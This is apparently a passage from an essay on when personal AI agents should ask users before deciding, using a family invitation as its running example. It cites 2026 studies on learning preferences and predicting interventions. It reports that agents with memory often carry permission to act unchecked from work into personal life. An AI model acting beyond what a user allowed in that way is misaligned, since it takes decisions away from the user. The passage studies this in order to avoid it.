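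Agents also apply such instructions too widely. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four models with simulated users based on renamed characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Each user had preferences about how an assistant should deal with them, including when it should act without asking, and some of these preferences differed between work and personal life. The assistants had to learn the preferences from the users' reactions over four simulated months.

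The best of four memory systems kept a running file of notes. When a preference differed between work and personal life, assistants with this file got both settings right 14% of the time, compared with 22% for assistants with no memory. The assistants with the file often applied a setting from one part of life to the other. That mistake would matter a lot for the invitations, because a user who lets an agent send work emails unchecked may want to see every message to the family.

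Assistants that were told the right setting chose it at least 96% of the time for every user and model. So a clear instruction works much better than an inference, provided the agent records where the instruction applies.

### Predicting whether the user wants to be asked

An agent could avoid even the general question by predicting whether the user would want to be asked about the uncle. This prediction is more likely to be about a preference the user already has, though it resembles the predictions that critics object to. A user who has never considered inviting the uncle may still feel strongly that nobody should make decisions about their family without them, and would say so however the agent phrased the question. The wish to be asked is then a formed preference that the agent can predict correctly or incorrectly, even though the user has no formed preference about inviting the uncle.

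*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, includes users who explicitly say they want to be asked. One tells the agent "Ask me before you book one" and decides only when asked. These users keep their original requirement in 54% of cases, so an agent that guessed their decision would do little better than chance, even though it knows for certain that they want to be asked.

Some users have no settled view about being asked, so the same objection applies to predicting whether they want to be. The agent could go on to predict whether the user would want to be asked about being asked, but at some point it has to act. It should then consider which mistake would be worse. Asking a user who didn't want to be asked wastes a minute and leaves the decision with them, while deciding for a user who did want to be asked takes the decision away, perhaps without their ever finding out.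 So a predicted wish to be asked is a good reason to ask, but a predicted "you decide" doesn't give the agent the authority that a real one would.

Because of this difference, the prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a user who wants to be asked loses the equivalent of eight minutes by not making the decision, and a user who doesn't want to be asked loses nothing. On the earlier numbers, asking is worthwhile once the expected loss passes 1.9 minutes, so the agent should ask if there is more than about a 24% chance (1.9 / 8) that the user wants to be asked.

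Agents are still poor at this kind of prediction. In the test by Li and colleagues, assistants without memory picked the user's preferred way of working 49.6% of the time, and assistants with the best memory system did so 59.2% of the time. Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time. Preferences about what the assistant does, such as whether it asks before acting, were harder to predict than preferences about how it writes.

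In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people worked with a web agent on 400 tasks, and the researchers trained models to predict at which steps a user would intervene. They report a gain of more than 60 percentage points in accuracy, but their best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as always predicting that the user will not intervene. On a measure that balances missed interventions against false alarms, it scored 0.30, compared with 0.26 for always predicting that the user will intervene.

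Even so, 16 people rated an agent using these predictions 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the same agent without them. Twelve of the 16 were new participants, so some of the difference may be due to the change in raters.

Stepping in is also different from wanting to be asked. Users in Guo and colleagues' study often took over because the agent was stuck on a drop-down menu. Some didn't think to mention a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. A user who can't see the agent working may never step in, even over something they would have wanted to decide.

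Agents could learn more about when a user wants to be involved from replies such as "Thanks for checking" and "you didn't need to ask me that." But an agent gets this evidence only when it asks. If it wrongly concludes that the user doesn't want questions about family, it will stop asking them and get no replies that could correct it. To guard against this, it could occasionally ask about a choice it expects the user to leave to the agent, starting with choices where an unnecessary question would do no harm.

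Some users would rather not be asked about the uncle because the subject is painful. The agent might predict this correctly and still not know what to do about his invitation. It could mention that one relative's invitation is undecided, without naming him, and let the user decide now, delegate the decision or leave it until later. This is gentler than asking about him directly, and the user still learns that they need to decide before the invitations go out.
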